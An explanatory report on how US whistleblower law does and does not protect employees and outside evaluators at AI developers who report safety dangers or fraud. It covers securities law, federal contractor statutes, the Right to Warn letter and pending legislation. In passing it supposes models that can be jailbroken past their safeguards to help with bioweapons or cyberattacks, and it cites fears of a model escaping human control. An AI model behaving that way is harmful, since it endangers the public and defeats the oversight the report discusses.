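# US whistleblower protections for employees of AI developers, and how civil society feedback reaches legislators

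## What is whistleblower protection, and why is it an issue at AI companies?

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work. Their employer may retaliate by firing, demoting or threatening them, or by damaging their reputation so that nobody else in the field will hire them. Whistleblower protection laws make some of this retaliation illegal. The United States has many of these laws, but Congress and the states wrote most of them for other industries, and an employee of an AI company may find that none of them applies.

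The gap matters because an American employer normally needs no reason to fire someone. Every state except Montana presumes that employment is "at will", which the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) explains as meaning that the employer can end the job at any time, for any reason except an illegal one, or for no reason. In California, home to most frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), the Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024) lets either side end a job that has no fixed term by giving notice. A contract can change the default, but US companies usually negotiate individual contracts only with high-level staff. For an ordinary engineer or safety researcher, whether a firing was legal therefore usually depends on whether some law forbade the employer's reason.

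USAGov's *Termination guidance for employers* lists retaliation for reporting "illegal or unsafe workplace practices" among the forbidden reasons for firing someone, but this protection is not general. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Congress has instead legislated sector by sector. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists protections for nuclear energy in 1978, the federal government's own workforce in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that handles many retaliation complaints, enforces 25 such laws. OSHA's *Statutes* covers areas from asbestos and pipelines to shipping containers, but has no entry for AI. Tech workers have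 no dedicated statute and must see whether a law written for another purpose covers them, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* by the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises House members on these laws.

### Five questions to ask of any whistleblower law

1. Whom does it cover? Current and former employees, typically. Some laws add applicants, interns and volunteers, and the federal law on reporting antitrust crimes also covers contractors, subcontractors and agents.
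2. What may they report? Usually a listed kind of misconduct, such as securities fraud, an antitrust violation or a hazard on a railroad.
3. To whom may they report it? The texts in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) differ widely here. The anti-money-laundering law protects reports to federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor. A 1980 law on asbestos in schools protects employees who bring the problem to the attention of the public.
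4. How does a worker prove retaliation? Some laws ask for much stronger evidence than others that the report caused the firing.
5. What can the worker win? Often the job back, lost wages and legal fees. At the bottom of the range is the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act, which prohibits retaliation and gives the victim no means of seeking relief.

A report is a protected disclosure if it meets a statute's conditions on content, recipient and manner. If it fails any of them, the worker may still be subject to the at-will rule, however serious the subject of the report. An engineer who tells a regulator about a hazard can therefore be in quite a different legal position from one who tells a newspaper about it.

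Workers can also lose a retaliation claim by missing the filing deadline, which is 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act and three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal employees in the executive branch. Private-sector claims usually start with a complaint to the Secretary of Labor, which leads to an investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*. Under some statutes, including the antitrust and money-laundering ones, a worker who has no final decision after 180 days can take the case to a federal court.

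### Being wrong, and reporting what is legal

Many of these laws protect a whistleblower who turns out to be mistaken, provided the belief was reasonable. For federal employees, the core test is whether peers with equivalent knowledge could agree with the concern, according to the *Whistleblower Protection Act Fact Sheet* (2024). Suppose an evaluator at an AI company reports that a model can get around its safeguards, but the result later proves to be caused by a bug in the test. Under a reasonable-belief standard, the evaluator would still be protected if a colleague looking at the same data could have reached the same conclusion at the time.

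But the belief has to be about something the statute covers, and this is the most important distinction for AI. Some laws protect only reports of a violation of law. They cover an employee who reasonably but wrongly thinks the company broke a rule, but not one who thinks people may die from conduct the employee knows is legal.

Other laws protect reports of danger whether or not the danger involves a violation of law. The U.S. Code's provisions on federal employees' disclosures list "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" separately from a violation of law, so reporting either is enough. In the private sector, railroads may not punish a worker for "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition", according to the statute on OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)* page. The 2009 economic stimulus act gave employees of organizations that received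 its money a similar right to report substantial and specific dangers connected with the funds.

To illustrate the difference, the Institute for Law & AI describes a safety test showing that a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets a model past its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the test wants to tell the government. California's general whistleblower statute would not protect that employee unless the release broke a law or regulation. SB 53, the state's newer frontier AI law, now provides some of the missing protection.

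Protection for reports of danger is limited when the danger must be "substantial and specific." The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, uses the same wording, and Bullock and Arnold (2025) conclude in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it would probably exclude reports of highly speculative future harms. A general fear that some later model will escape human control may well not be specific enough, unlike a test result about bioweapons.

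### Proving that the report was the reason

Employers rarely write down that they fired someone for speaking up, so retaliation cases depend heavily on the standard of proof. Whistleblower advocates prefer the "contributing factor" standard, which a 2024 Supreme Court case about a bank illustrates.

Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the securities firm UBS, and regulations required him to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew the reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong performance review, told him to write what the business line wanted. The supervisor later recommended removing Murray from his position, and UBS fired him. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray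 had to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like personal hostility. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024).

Under the standard the Court applied, the worker must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The report need not be the main reason, and the worker need not show malice. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher bar, that it would have fired the worker even without the report. UBS and its supporters objected that innocent employers would be liable for legitimate decisions. The Court answered that an employer with a legitimate reason can prove it at the second step, and that Congress had deliberately made the test friendly to workers.

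A worker can meet the first step with circumstantial evidence. Under the 2009 stimulus act, the worker can show either that the official responsible for the punishment knew of the report, or that the punishment came soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to connect the two. A worker with the same facts can lose under a statute that uses a stricter test.

### Protection is different from a reward

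The very large payments that often appear in news stories about whistleblowers come from reward programs, which pay people for useful tips and are separate from bans on retaliation. The best-known program is run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of stocks and bonds. Bullock and Arnold count more than $2.2 billion in SEC awards to more than 444 people from 2012 to mid-2025. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Internal Revenue Service and the Justice Department have whistleblower programs too. Luskin cites Justice Department figures in which whistleblower tips account for nearly $53 billion, or around 70%, of the civil money that the government recovered in fraud cases from 1987 to 2023.

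Tips are valuable to governments, but the federal AI bill would protect whistleblowers without paying them. Luskin explains that Congress usually offers awards only in industries for which it has set overall standards, and it has set none for AI. For most employees at AI companies, the practical question is whether they can report a problem without losing their job.

### What AI employees know that outsiders don't

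Secrecy is common in business, and the long-standing argument for protecting insiders is that they see trouble before regulators do. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* applies this argument to technology companies in general, using Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower of 2021, as its main example.

One reason the case is stronger for AI is that so much of the evidence is inside the companies. Their staff run the safety tests, see the incidents, and know whether the safeguards work. Bullock and Arnold write that often the only people able to identify a model's risks will be those who helped create it. Governments can also learn about these risks through outside audits, tests before release and incident reports. Bullock and Arnold noted in June 2025 that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory,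 though states have since begun to. Even mandatory reporting may not replace whistleblowers, since the SEC still relies on tips in a heavily regulated market with extensive disclosure rules.

Whistleblower protection is also an issue at AI companies because the law is so far behind the technology. Bullock and Arnold ask readers to imagine a company whose newest model, with a bit of jailbreaking, can plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get around, releases the model, and misstates the test results in public. Nobody could say with confidence whether the company had broken the law, though after a disaster a prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits. If an employee had quietly taken the results to a government agency and lost their job for it, their legal recourse in mid-2025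 would have been doubtful. Bullock and Arnold compare this to Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999, whose successors operated in a legal gray area until the Supreme Court stepped in in 2005.

There are legitimate reasons to keep some information at AI companies confidential. A law that protected every leak would let a departing employee take a company's research to a competitor, or publish a dangerous capability for anyone to copy. These risks justify limiting which recipients and subjects the law covers, but they don't justify firing someone for telling a regulator about a failed safety test.

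### The Right to Warn letter

These arguments reached a wide public on June 4, 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter came a few weeks after news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it. AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reports in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that two former OpenAI employees organized the letter: Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had refused to sign such an agreement, and Daniel Ziegler, an engineer. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free.

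Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, TIME reported, and six of the thirteen withheld their names. The signatures are themselves some evidence for the letter's claims, since all four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

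The signatories described risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to the loss of control of AI systems and human extinction. They wrote that companies held a great deal of private information about these risks, but had only weak duties to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, they argued, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. In the sentence that later advocates have quoted most, they called the usual protections for whistleblowers "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", and added that no regulation yet covered many of the dangers they had in mind.

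They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding economic benefits that a person has already earned;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns with those bodies or with the public as long as they protect trade secrets;
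- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the most radical and the most heavily qualified. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should use it first. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to go to the public. Few employers would readily agree to that. The federal bill that followed protects reports to the government and inside the company, but not reports to the press.

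The letter addressed all four of its requests to companies and contained no draft law or appeal to Congress. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. Google did not comment. Legislators still took up the signatories' diagnosis. William Saunders, one of the former OpenAI employees, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that stronger whistleblower protections were urgently needed, and Grassley introduced his bill the next May. California's state senate had passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill with whistleblower provisions, before the letter appeared, though the governor later vetoed it. In the letter, people affected by the problem described it themselves, and much of the later debate starts from their claim about illegal activity.

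Within days, TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the claim was right. Stephen Kohn, who represents whistleblowers, believed that AI employees had more protection than they thought. He said that about 45 states let workers sue over a firing that violates public policy, and that a valid concern about a catastrophe should qualify without proof that anyone broke a law. That reading is optimistic, because most states that recognize such claims accept only policies already expressed in a constitution or statute, according to NCSL. Workers need to know whether they are protected before they risk their careers, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that even those with a lawyer often can't predict the outcome.

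Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower advocacy group, called employees of privately held companies like OpenAI "very vulnerable legally". Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, saw little federal protection for them unless their concern fit an existing statute. He gave the example of a company that lies to its investors about the risks of its AI. An employee who reports the lie might be protected as a witness to securities fraud, even if the law would not protect them for reporting the danger itself.

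## When does securities law protect AI company employees?

Securities law protects employees who report that their company is deceiving investors, mainly through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Sarbanes-Oxley applies mostly to publicly traded companies, so it became much more relevant to the AI industry in 2026, when Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public.

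### What Sarbanes-Oxley covers

The whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is section 806 (18 U.S.C. 1514A). According to the text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, it applies to any company that has a class of securities registered under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 or must file regular reports with the SEC, which in practice includes nearly every company on a US exchange. It also applies to subsidiaries included in those companies' consolidated financial statements, to the major credit rating agencies, and to the contractors, subcontractors and agents of all these companies.

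Employees have protection if they report conduct that they reasonably believe to be one of six things:

- mail fraud;
- wire fraud, meaning a scheme to get money or property by deception over electronic communications;
- bank fraud;
- securities fraud;
- a violation of any SEC rule or regulation;
- a violation of any federal law on fraud against shareholders.

The report can go to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, to a member or committee of Congress, or to someone inside the company who supervises the employee or has authority to investigate or stop misconduct. A compliance officer would normally qualify, but a friend on the same research team probably wouldn't. The press and state regulators are not on the list.

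A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days from the retaliation, or from learning of it, to file a complaint with the Labor Department. That is short, but six times as long as the Occupational Safety and Health Act allows. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, the worker can start the case again in federal court and ask for a jury.

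A worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The statute does not list punitive damages. AI researchers often receive much of their pay in shares, so the value of their lost pay may be in dispute. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a policy analysis from two advocacy organizations, describes the case law on unvested shares as unsettled.

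Section 806 overrides any agreement or company policy that waives these rights, and a company cannot use an arbitration clause in an employment contract to keep a dispute over them out of court. The section also leaves other federal and state rights intact, so a worker may have a state claim as well.

### Which AI developers does it cover?

At the start of 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covered AI staff at Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not at Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. In *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, January 2026), two whistleblower lawyers wrote that the act might protect employees of listed companies with AI products. Many of the people who had spoken out about AI safety by then had worked at OpenAI, so the act was not much help to them.

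The law has not changed since, but two major AI developers are now publicly traded. SpaceX bought xAI in February and went public on June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

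OpenAI is still private. It submitted a confidential draft filing for a listing in June, AP (2026) reported, but a draft does not register any securities, so it does not bring OpenAI under section 806. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since postponed the listing to 2027, and in September he called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026). The plan was still for 2027 as of December 4 (Constantin, 2026).

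| Developer | Status in early December 2026 | Does section 806 cover its employees? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November 19, 2026 | Yes |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | Parent company, Alphabet, is listed | Yes |
| Meta | Listed | Yes |
| Microsoft | Listed | Yes |
| xAI | Owned by SpaceX, listed since June 12, 2026 | Yes, through SpaceX |
| OpenAI | Private, with a listing planned for 2027 | No, except perhaps as a contractor to a listed company |

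The entries for xAI and Google DeepMind depend on a correction Congress made in 2010. As Gitau and colleagues recount, the Labor Department had read the original act narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who had written the provision, protested, and Congress used Dodd-Frank to add subsidiaries explicitly. Without that amendment, a listed company could have put its AI lab in a subsidiary and argued that the lab's staff had no protection.

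Section 806 applies to companies that already have registered securities or reporting duties. If a developer fires someone a month before going public, that person would probably have no claim. If OpenAI lists in 2027, its staff will gain, without any vote in Congress, a federal protection they now lack.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

Developers use many outside firms, including some that test models for dangerous abilities. Most of these firms are private, which raises the question of whether their employees have any protection when they report fraud at a publicly traded client.

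In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* in March 2014, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that section 806 protects employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*. The plaintiffs had worked for private firms that managed mutual funds. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent.

Without limits, the decision could cover anyone who works for any business that supplies a listed company. Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies' Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014) describes possible limits that the Court raised in response to that worry but did not settle. One would exclude contractors whose work does not last for "a significant period of time". Another would protect a contractor's employees only when their report concerns the contractor's work for the public company.

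Both could matter for AI evaluators. A firm that tests every new model under a multiyear contract looks like a contractor, but one that gets access to a single model for two weeks before its release may not. Gitau and colleagues add that some evaluation organizations work with developers through unpaid partnerships, which may not make them contractors at all. They compare the evaluators' position to the one in *Lawson* to argue for new legislation. That seems the right use of the comparison, since it would be risky for an evaluator to rely on *Lawson* today.

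Even under a favorable reading, Section 806 only forbids punishing a worker in the terms of their employment. A developer unhappy with an evaluator's report could instead stop giving the evaluator's organization access to its models. That would hurt the organization, but the person who made the report might keep the same job and pay, and so have no obvious claim.

*Lawson* is also the reason for the "perhaps" for OpenAI. OpenAI sells services to listed companies, so an employee who reported that OpenAI was helping one of them defraud investors might argue that OpenAI was that company's contractor. That argument would be hard to make if the company were an ordinary customer, and it would not help an employee who reported on OpenAI's own business.

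### What the worker has to prove

Trevor Murray, the UBS strategist discussed in the previous section, sued under section 806, so an employee of Anthropic or Google would have to meet the same contributing-factor test. Congress borrowed the test from the aviation whistleblower law of 2000.

Section 806 forbids a company to fire, demote, threaten "or in any other manner discriminate against" a whistleblower. UBS argued that discrimination implies a hostile motive, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The Court reasoned that to discriminate normally means to treat differently, so an employer that treats a worker worse because of a protected report breaks the law even if nobody there feels any ill will toward the worker.

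This matters at a company where people believe in what they are building. A manager might like and respect a safety researcher but still remove her from a project because her reports keep delaying the launch. The manager's good will could have defeated her claim under the appeals court's rule, but it is irrelevant under the Supreme Court's.

The employer can defend itself by showing that it would have taken the same action against an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. A developer that closed an entire team, including people who had never complained, could have a strong defense, while one that singled out the only person who had written to the compliance office would struggle. The Supreme Court sent Murray's case back to the lower court, so its ruling was not a final victory for him.

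### Dodd-Frank pays more, but only after a report to the SEC

Dodd-Frank has its own ban on retaliation, which is better for workers in almost every respect. According to National Law Review, a worker can go directly to federal court without first complaining to the Labor Department, has six years to file instead of 180 days, and gets double the lost pay, with interest, if they win.

Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as a person who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws. But its ban on retaliation also covers disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, including reports to a supervisor. The Congressional Research Service identifies this mismatch as the source of the dispute in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* over who qualifies for Dodd-Frank's protection. Paul Somers, an executive at a real estate company, was fired after he reported suspected violations to senior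 management but not to the SEC.

The Supreme Court ruled against Somers in February 2018. All nine justices agreed that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation does not protect someone who has not reported to the SEC, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Articulates Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Definition in Digital Realty Trust* explains that the worker must have reported to the SEC before being fired or otherwise retaliated against.

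The result penalizes employees who raise a concern internally first, as most companies ask, and lose their job before they contact the SEC. They can sue under Sarbanes-Oxley if the company is listed, but they don't get double back pay or six years to sue. Murray, who told only his supervisor, was in this position.

Dodd-Frank also created the SEC's reward program, which SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind* calls a bounty system. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. It could in principle pay an AI employee a very large award for showing that a developer had lied to investors, but it would pay nothing for showing that a model was dangerous, because there would be no securities violation to punish.

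Dodd-Frank has one clear advantage over Sarbanes-Oxley for staff at OpenAI and smaller private developers, because it does not depend on a stock market listing. Its ban on retaliation applies to employers in general, and the rules against securities fraud also apply when a startup sells shares privately to investment funds. Luskin describes Dodd-Frank more narrowly, as an option when a listed or SEC-registered company breaks securities law in deploying its technology, marketing it or seeking investors. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, though the company was private. An OpenAI researcher who reasonably believes that the company has deceived its investors can therefore use Dodd-Frank, provided the researcher reports to the SEC before the company retaliates. A researcher who tells a manager first can still do this, but has no Dodd-Frank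 protection until the SEC has the report.

### A failed safety test at a listed company

Suppose a publicly traded AI developer states in its annual report that its newest model gave no useful help with biological weapons in any test. An evaluator who worked on the tests knows that the model gave substantial help in several of them. She emails the results to the company's head of compliance and writes that the annual report is false. Three weeks later, the company fires her.

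She has a good case under section 806. The company is listed, the head of compliance has authority to investigate, and SEC rules forbid false statements to investors about important matters. She has the test results, so her belief is probably reasonable even if the company's lawyers later find a way to defend the wording. The short gap between the email and the firing would help her show that the two were connected. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

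The company's best reply might be that investors don't care about the details of a safety test, so no reasonable person could have seen the error as fraud. That reply has become harder to make because Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). A company that discusses such risks when it sells shares can't easily claim that evidence about them is irrelevant to buyers.

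Dodd-Frank would not help the evaluator, because she never told the SEC. If she had sent the SEC the same email before the company fired her, she could sue for double back pay, and she might receive an award if the SEC collected a large enough penalty. If she had sent it only to a newspaper, neither statute would protect her.

Now suppose the annual report is accurate. It discloses that the model gave substantial help with biological weapons in some tests, that the safeguards may fail, and that the consequences could be catastrophic. The company releases the model anyway, and the evaluator warns the same head of compliance in writing that people may die.

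The danger is as great as before, but the company has told its investors the truth. Unless she can point to some other fraud or a broken SEC rule, section 806 does not protect her, and securities law does not stop the company from firing her for the email. Writing to the SEC would not help either, since her letter would contain no information about a securities violation.

Perversely, the more candid a developer is with investors about a danger, the less securities law protects an employee who reports it.

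Many cases fall between these two. If the annual report did not mention the tests, the evaluator would have to argue that the omission made another statement misleading, such as a claim that the company releases only models that pass its safety tests. If the company warned in the report that models "could" help with weapons when it knew that this one already did, the warning might be misleading. If the company had lied to a business customer rather than to investors, she could argue that this was wire fraud, which section 806 lists separately from fraud against shareholders, though some courts have still required a connection to shareholders.

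### Guessing whether a danger is financial enough

An employee has to think about all this before making the report, usually without a lawyer. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in November 2023 after the failed attempt to remove Altman, made this objection in remarks quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024). She said people inside these companies don't want to guess whether a matter is "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC's protections to cover them.

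The reasonable-belief standard only partly resolves the objection, because the evaluator's belief must still be about fraud or a broken rule, not just bioweapons. Someone who measures what a model can do may never have read the company's securities filings.

A well-advised whistleblower can sometimes gain protection under securities law by presenting a public danger as a deception of investors. Frances Haugen was concerned about hate speech, misinformation and harm to children at Facebook, but as Bloomberg Tax explains, she used the SEC's whistleblower protections by claiming that the company had misled investors. Facebook was a listed company, and she had internal documents to compare with its public statements. This approach suits people who plan a disclosure in advance. It is much less useful to an engineer who objects to a launch in a meeting, doesn't mention investors, and loses their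 job a week later.

Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, was fairly optimistic about state law in June 2024 but much less so that November. He told Bloomberg Tax that existing protections would not cover the vast majority of issues arising from new technology, and that courts would be reluctant to act where Congress had not.

Even a report that qualifies may not reach anyone who can deal with the danger. The SEC can penalize a developer for telling investors that a model passed a test it had failed, but it has no general power to stop the model's release.

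## Which other federal laws can protect AI company employees?

Securities law did not protect the evaluator whose company had been honest with investors about its dangerous model. Two laws on federal contractors might, because AI developers sell to the government and these laws protect reports of a serious danger even when nobody has broken a rule. The other federal laws that might help AI staff mostly concern fraud, crime or conditions at work.

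### Contractors' employees may report a danger

The general contractor law is 41 U.S.C. 4712. A very similar law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, applies to contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. Section 4712 in the U.S. Code covers employees of contractors, subcontractors and organizations with federal grants, so it can reach a nonprofit that evaluates models with federal research money as well as a developer. The copy of the statute in CustomsMobile's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information* lists what these employees may report, if they reasonably believe they have evidence of it:

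- serious mismanagement of federal contracts or grants;
- large-scale waste of federal money;
- misuse of authority in connection with federal contracts or grants;
- a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety";
- breaches of the laws and rules that govern federal contracts or grants.

Every item except the one on dangers mentions federal contracts, grants or money, which suggests that Congress chose not to require a link to a contract for dangers. On that reading, anyone who works for a company with a federal contract could report a danger from any of its models, including one the government never bought.

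A company's lawyers could reasonably point out in reply that Congress put section 4712 among the laws on public contracts, and that its complaint procedure assumes some agency has a stake in the matter. A developer's only federal customer might be the Agriculture Department, which uses its chatbot to answer farmers' questions. If an employee reported that an unreleased research model could help people make biological weapons, and the company fired him, the Secretary of Agriculture would decide whether the company had to take him back, which Congress seems unlikely to have intended.

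The broad reading still fits the words better. But an employee who can connect the danger to a contract should do so in the report itself, for instance by pointing out that the agency uses the same model or will soon receive it. Doing so has no downside and removes the company's best argument.

It can also be hard to tell whether a company is a contractor, because that can depend on the legal form of its government deals, which few engineers know. In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI an award worth up to $200 million through an "other transaction agreement", which lets the department pay for prototypes outside the normal purchasing rules. Congress defined these agreements as distinct from contracts and grants, so a developer could argue that such an agreement doesn't bring its staff under section 4701. An ordinary contract with any other agency might still bring them under section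 4712.

### Who may receive the report

Under both laws, employees can report to a member of Congress or a congressional committee, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the Government Accountability Office, a law enforcement agency, a court or a grand jury. They can also report to the federal official who manages the contract, or to someone at the company whose job includes investigating or dealing with misconduct.

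The list does not include journalists, and a federal office does not qualify just because it has AI expertise. Staff at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would count only if they oversaw the relevant contract, even though the center tests frontier models and is an obvious place to send a worrying test result. An employee who wants this protection would be safer writing to an inspector general, even one who knows much less about AI.

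### How a complaint proceeds

A complaint about retaliation is separate from the report about the danger. Someone who suffers retaliation has three years to file one with the inspector general of the agency involved, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley.

At the SBA, the federal agency for small businesses, the inspector general then has 180 days to investigate and report, or to dismiss the complaint because it is frivolous, the law doesn't cover it, or another proceeding has already dealt with it. The worker can agree to an extension of up to 180 days. The report goes to the worker, the employer and the head of the agency, who has 30 days under the statute to decide whether the employer retaliated. The agency head can order the company to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages, other damages and legal fees.

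The agency that judges the company may also depend on its product, but Congress gave workers a way around this conflict of interest. If the agency head refuses relief, or 210 days pass without a decision and the worker has not agreed to an extension, the worker can bring a new case in federal court with a jury. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes federal statutes, gives the deadline for that lawsuit as two years after the worker has exhausted the agency process. In court the worker need only meet the contributing-factor test, as Trevor Murray did against UBS.

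The biggest exception is for intelligence work. Section 4712 does not apply to intelligence agencies, and it does not protect their contractors' employees who disclose information about an agency's activities or anything they discovered while working for it. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw while adapting a model for an intelligence agency therefore has less protection than one who finds the same flaw while adapting it for the Agriculture Department. Neither law authorizes anyone to disclose classified information to a person who isn't cleared to receive it.

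### The 2026 contractor bill

Congress has spent much of 2026 on three versions of the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, which would fill this gap and several others. The Senate passed S. 874 on April 29, according to The Lobby News' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, but the House left it pending. On May 21 the Senate passed a new version, S. 4631, without objection. The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote in July, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

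The House debated S. 4631 on November 30. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) describes speeches by two members, both of whom supported the bill. The chair ruled that the ayes had won the voice vote, but Representative Grothman of Wisconsin, who had brought the bill to the floor, objected that too few members were present, which is a common way to force a recorded vote. The House scheduled that vote for December 1, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), which lists the bill "as amended". The Senate would have to accept any House amendment before the bill could go to the President, and the bill will die if it is not finished when this Congress ends in early January.

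The text of S. 4631 in the Congressional Record (2026) would make these changes, several of which matter for AI:

- It would repeal the exception for intelligence work.
- It would protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to a federal contract or grant.
- It would void agreements, signed before any dispute, to take retaliation claims to private arbitration.
- It would stop federal officials from asking a contractor to retaliate, and let an agency head propose discipline for an official who does.
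- It would protect contractors, subcontractors and grantees themselves as well as their employees.

Protecting contractors themselves could help outside evaluation organizations, which have no obvious remedy under Sarbanes-Oxley if a developer cuts off their access to models. Under the Senate's text, an organization that was a subcontractor on a federal project might be able to file a complaint in its own name.

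The arbitration change addresses a problem with section 4712, which already bars employers from making workers waive their rights. In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020), a federal appeals court held that this ban did not stop a company from sending a contractor employee's claim to arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so the public might never learn about the danger the employee was fired for reporting.

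The Senate's text would also slightly strengthen the argument that a reported danger needs no link to a contract. Section 4712 now lists all the reportable subjects in one sentence. The bill would put dangers in their own clause, separate from the one on contracts and federal funds, as section 4701 already does. But it would not change the wording, so the doubt would remain.

The bill would cover former employees only if they made their report before they left. It would protect someone whose old employer later blacklists them over that report, but not a researcher who resigns first and then warns Congress, as some of the best-known AI whistleblowers have done.

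It is uncertain how much of this will become law. The House's July bill leaves out intelligence contractors, according to FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*, and the House may have amended the Senate's bill to match. The main opposition doesn't seem to be to the idea itself, since versions of the bill passed both chambers without a recorded vote and more than 200 organizations support it.

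### When the government is the victim of fraud

The False Claims Act makes companies pay when they knowingly cheat the federal government out of money. *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for people in the industry by the AI advocacy group Encode, lists it among the laws that offer both protection and a possible reward. The Act's ban on retaliation, 31 U.S.C. 3730(h), covers employees, contractors and agents.

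In a plausible AI case, an agency's contract requires a model to pass certain security tests. The model fails, but the developer certifies that it passed, and the agency pays. An engineer who objects to the false certification to her manager is protected, because the False Claims Act covers lawful "efforts to stop" a violation and doesn't limit whom she can tell. She can sue directly in federal court within three years of the retaliation, and if she wins, she gets her job back and double her lost pay.

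She would have to show that she reasonably believed there was fraud, and her case would be stronger if the false statement mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court said in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that if the government pays in full while knowing that a contractor broke a requirement, the payment is strong evidence against a fraud claim. Many agencies want the newest models enough to accept some known flaws. If the agency had seen the failed tests and bought the model anyway, the developer would have a much better defense.

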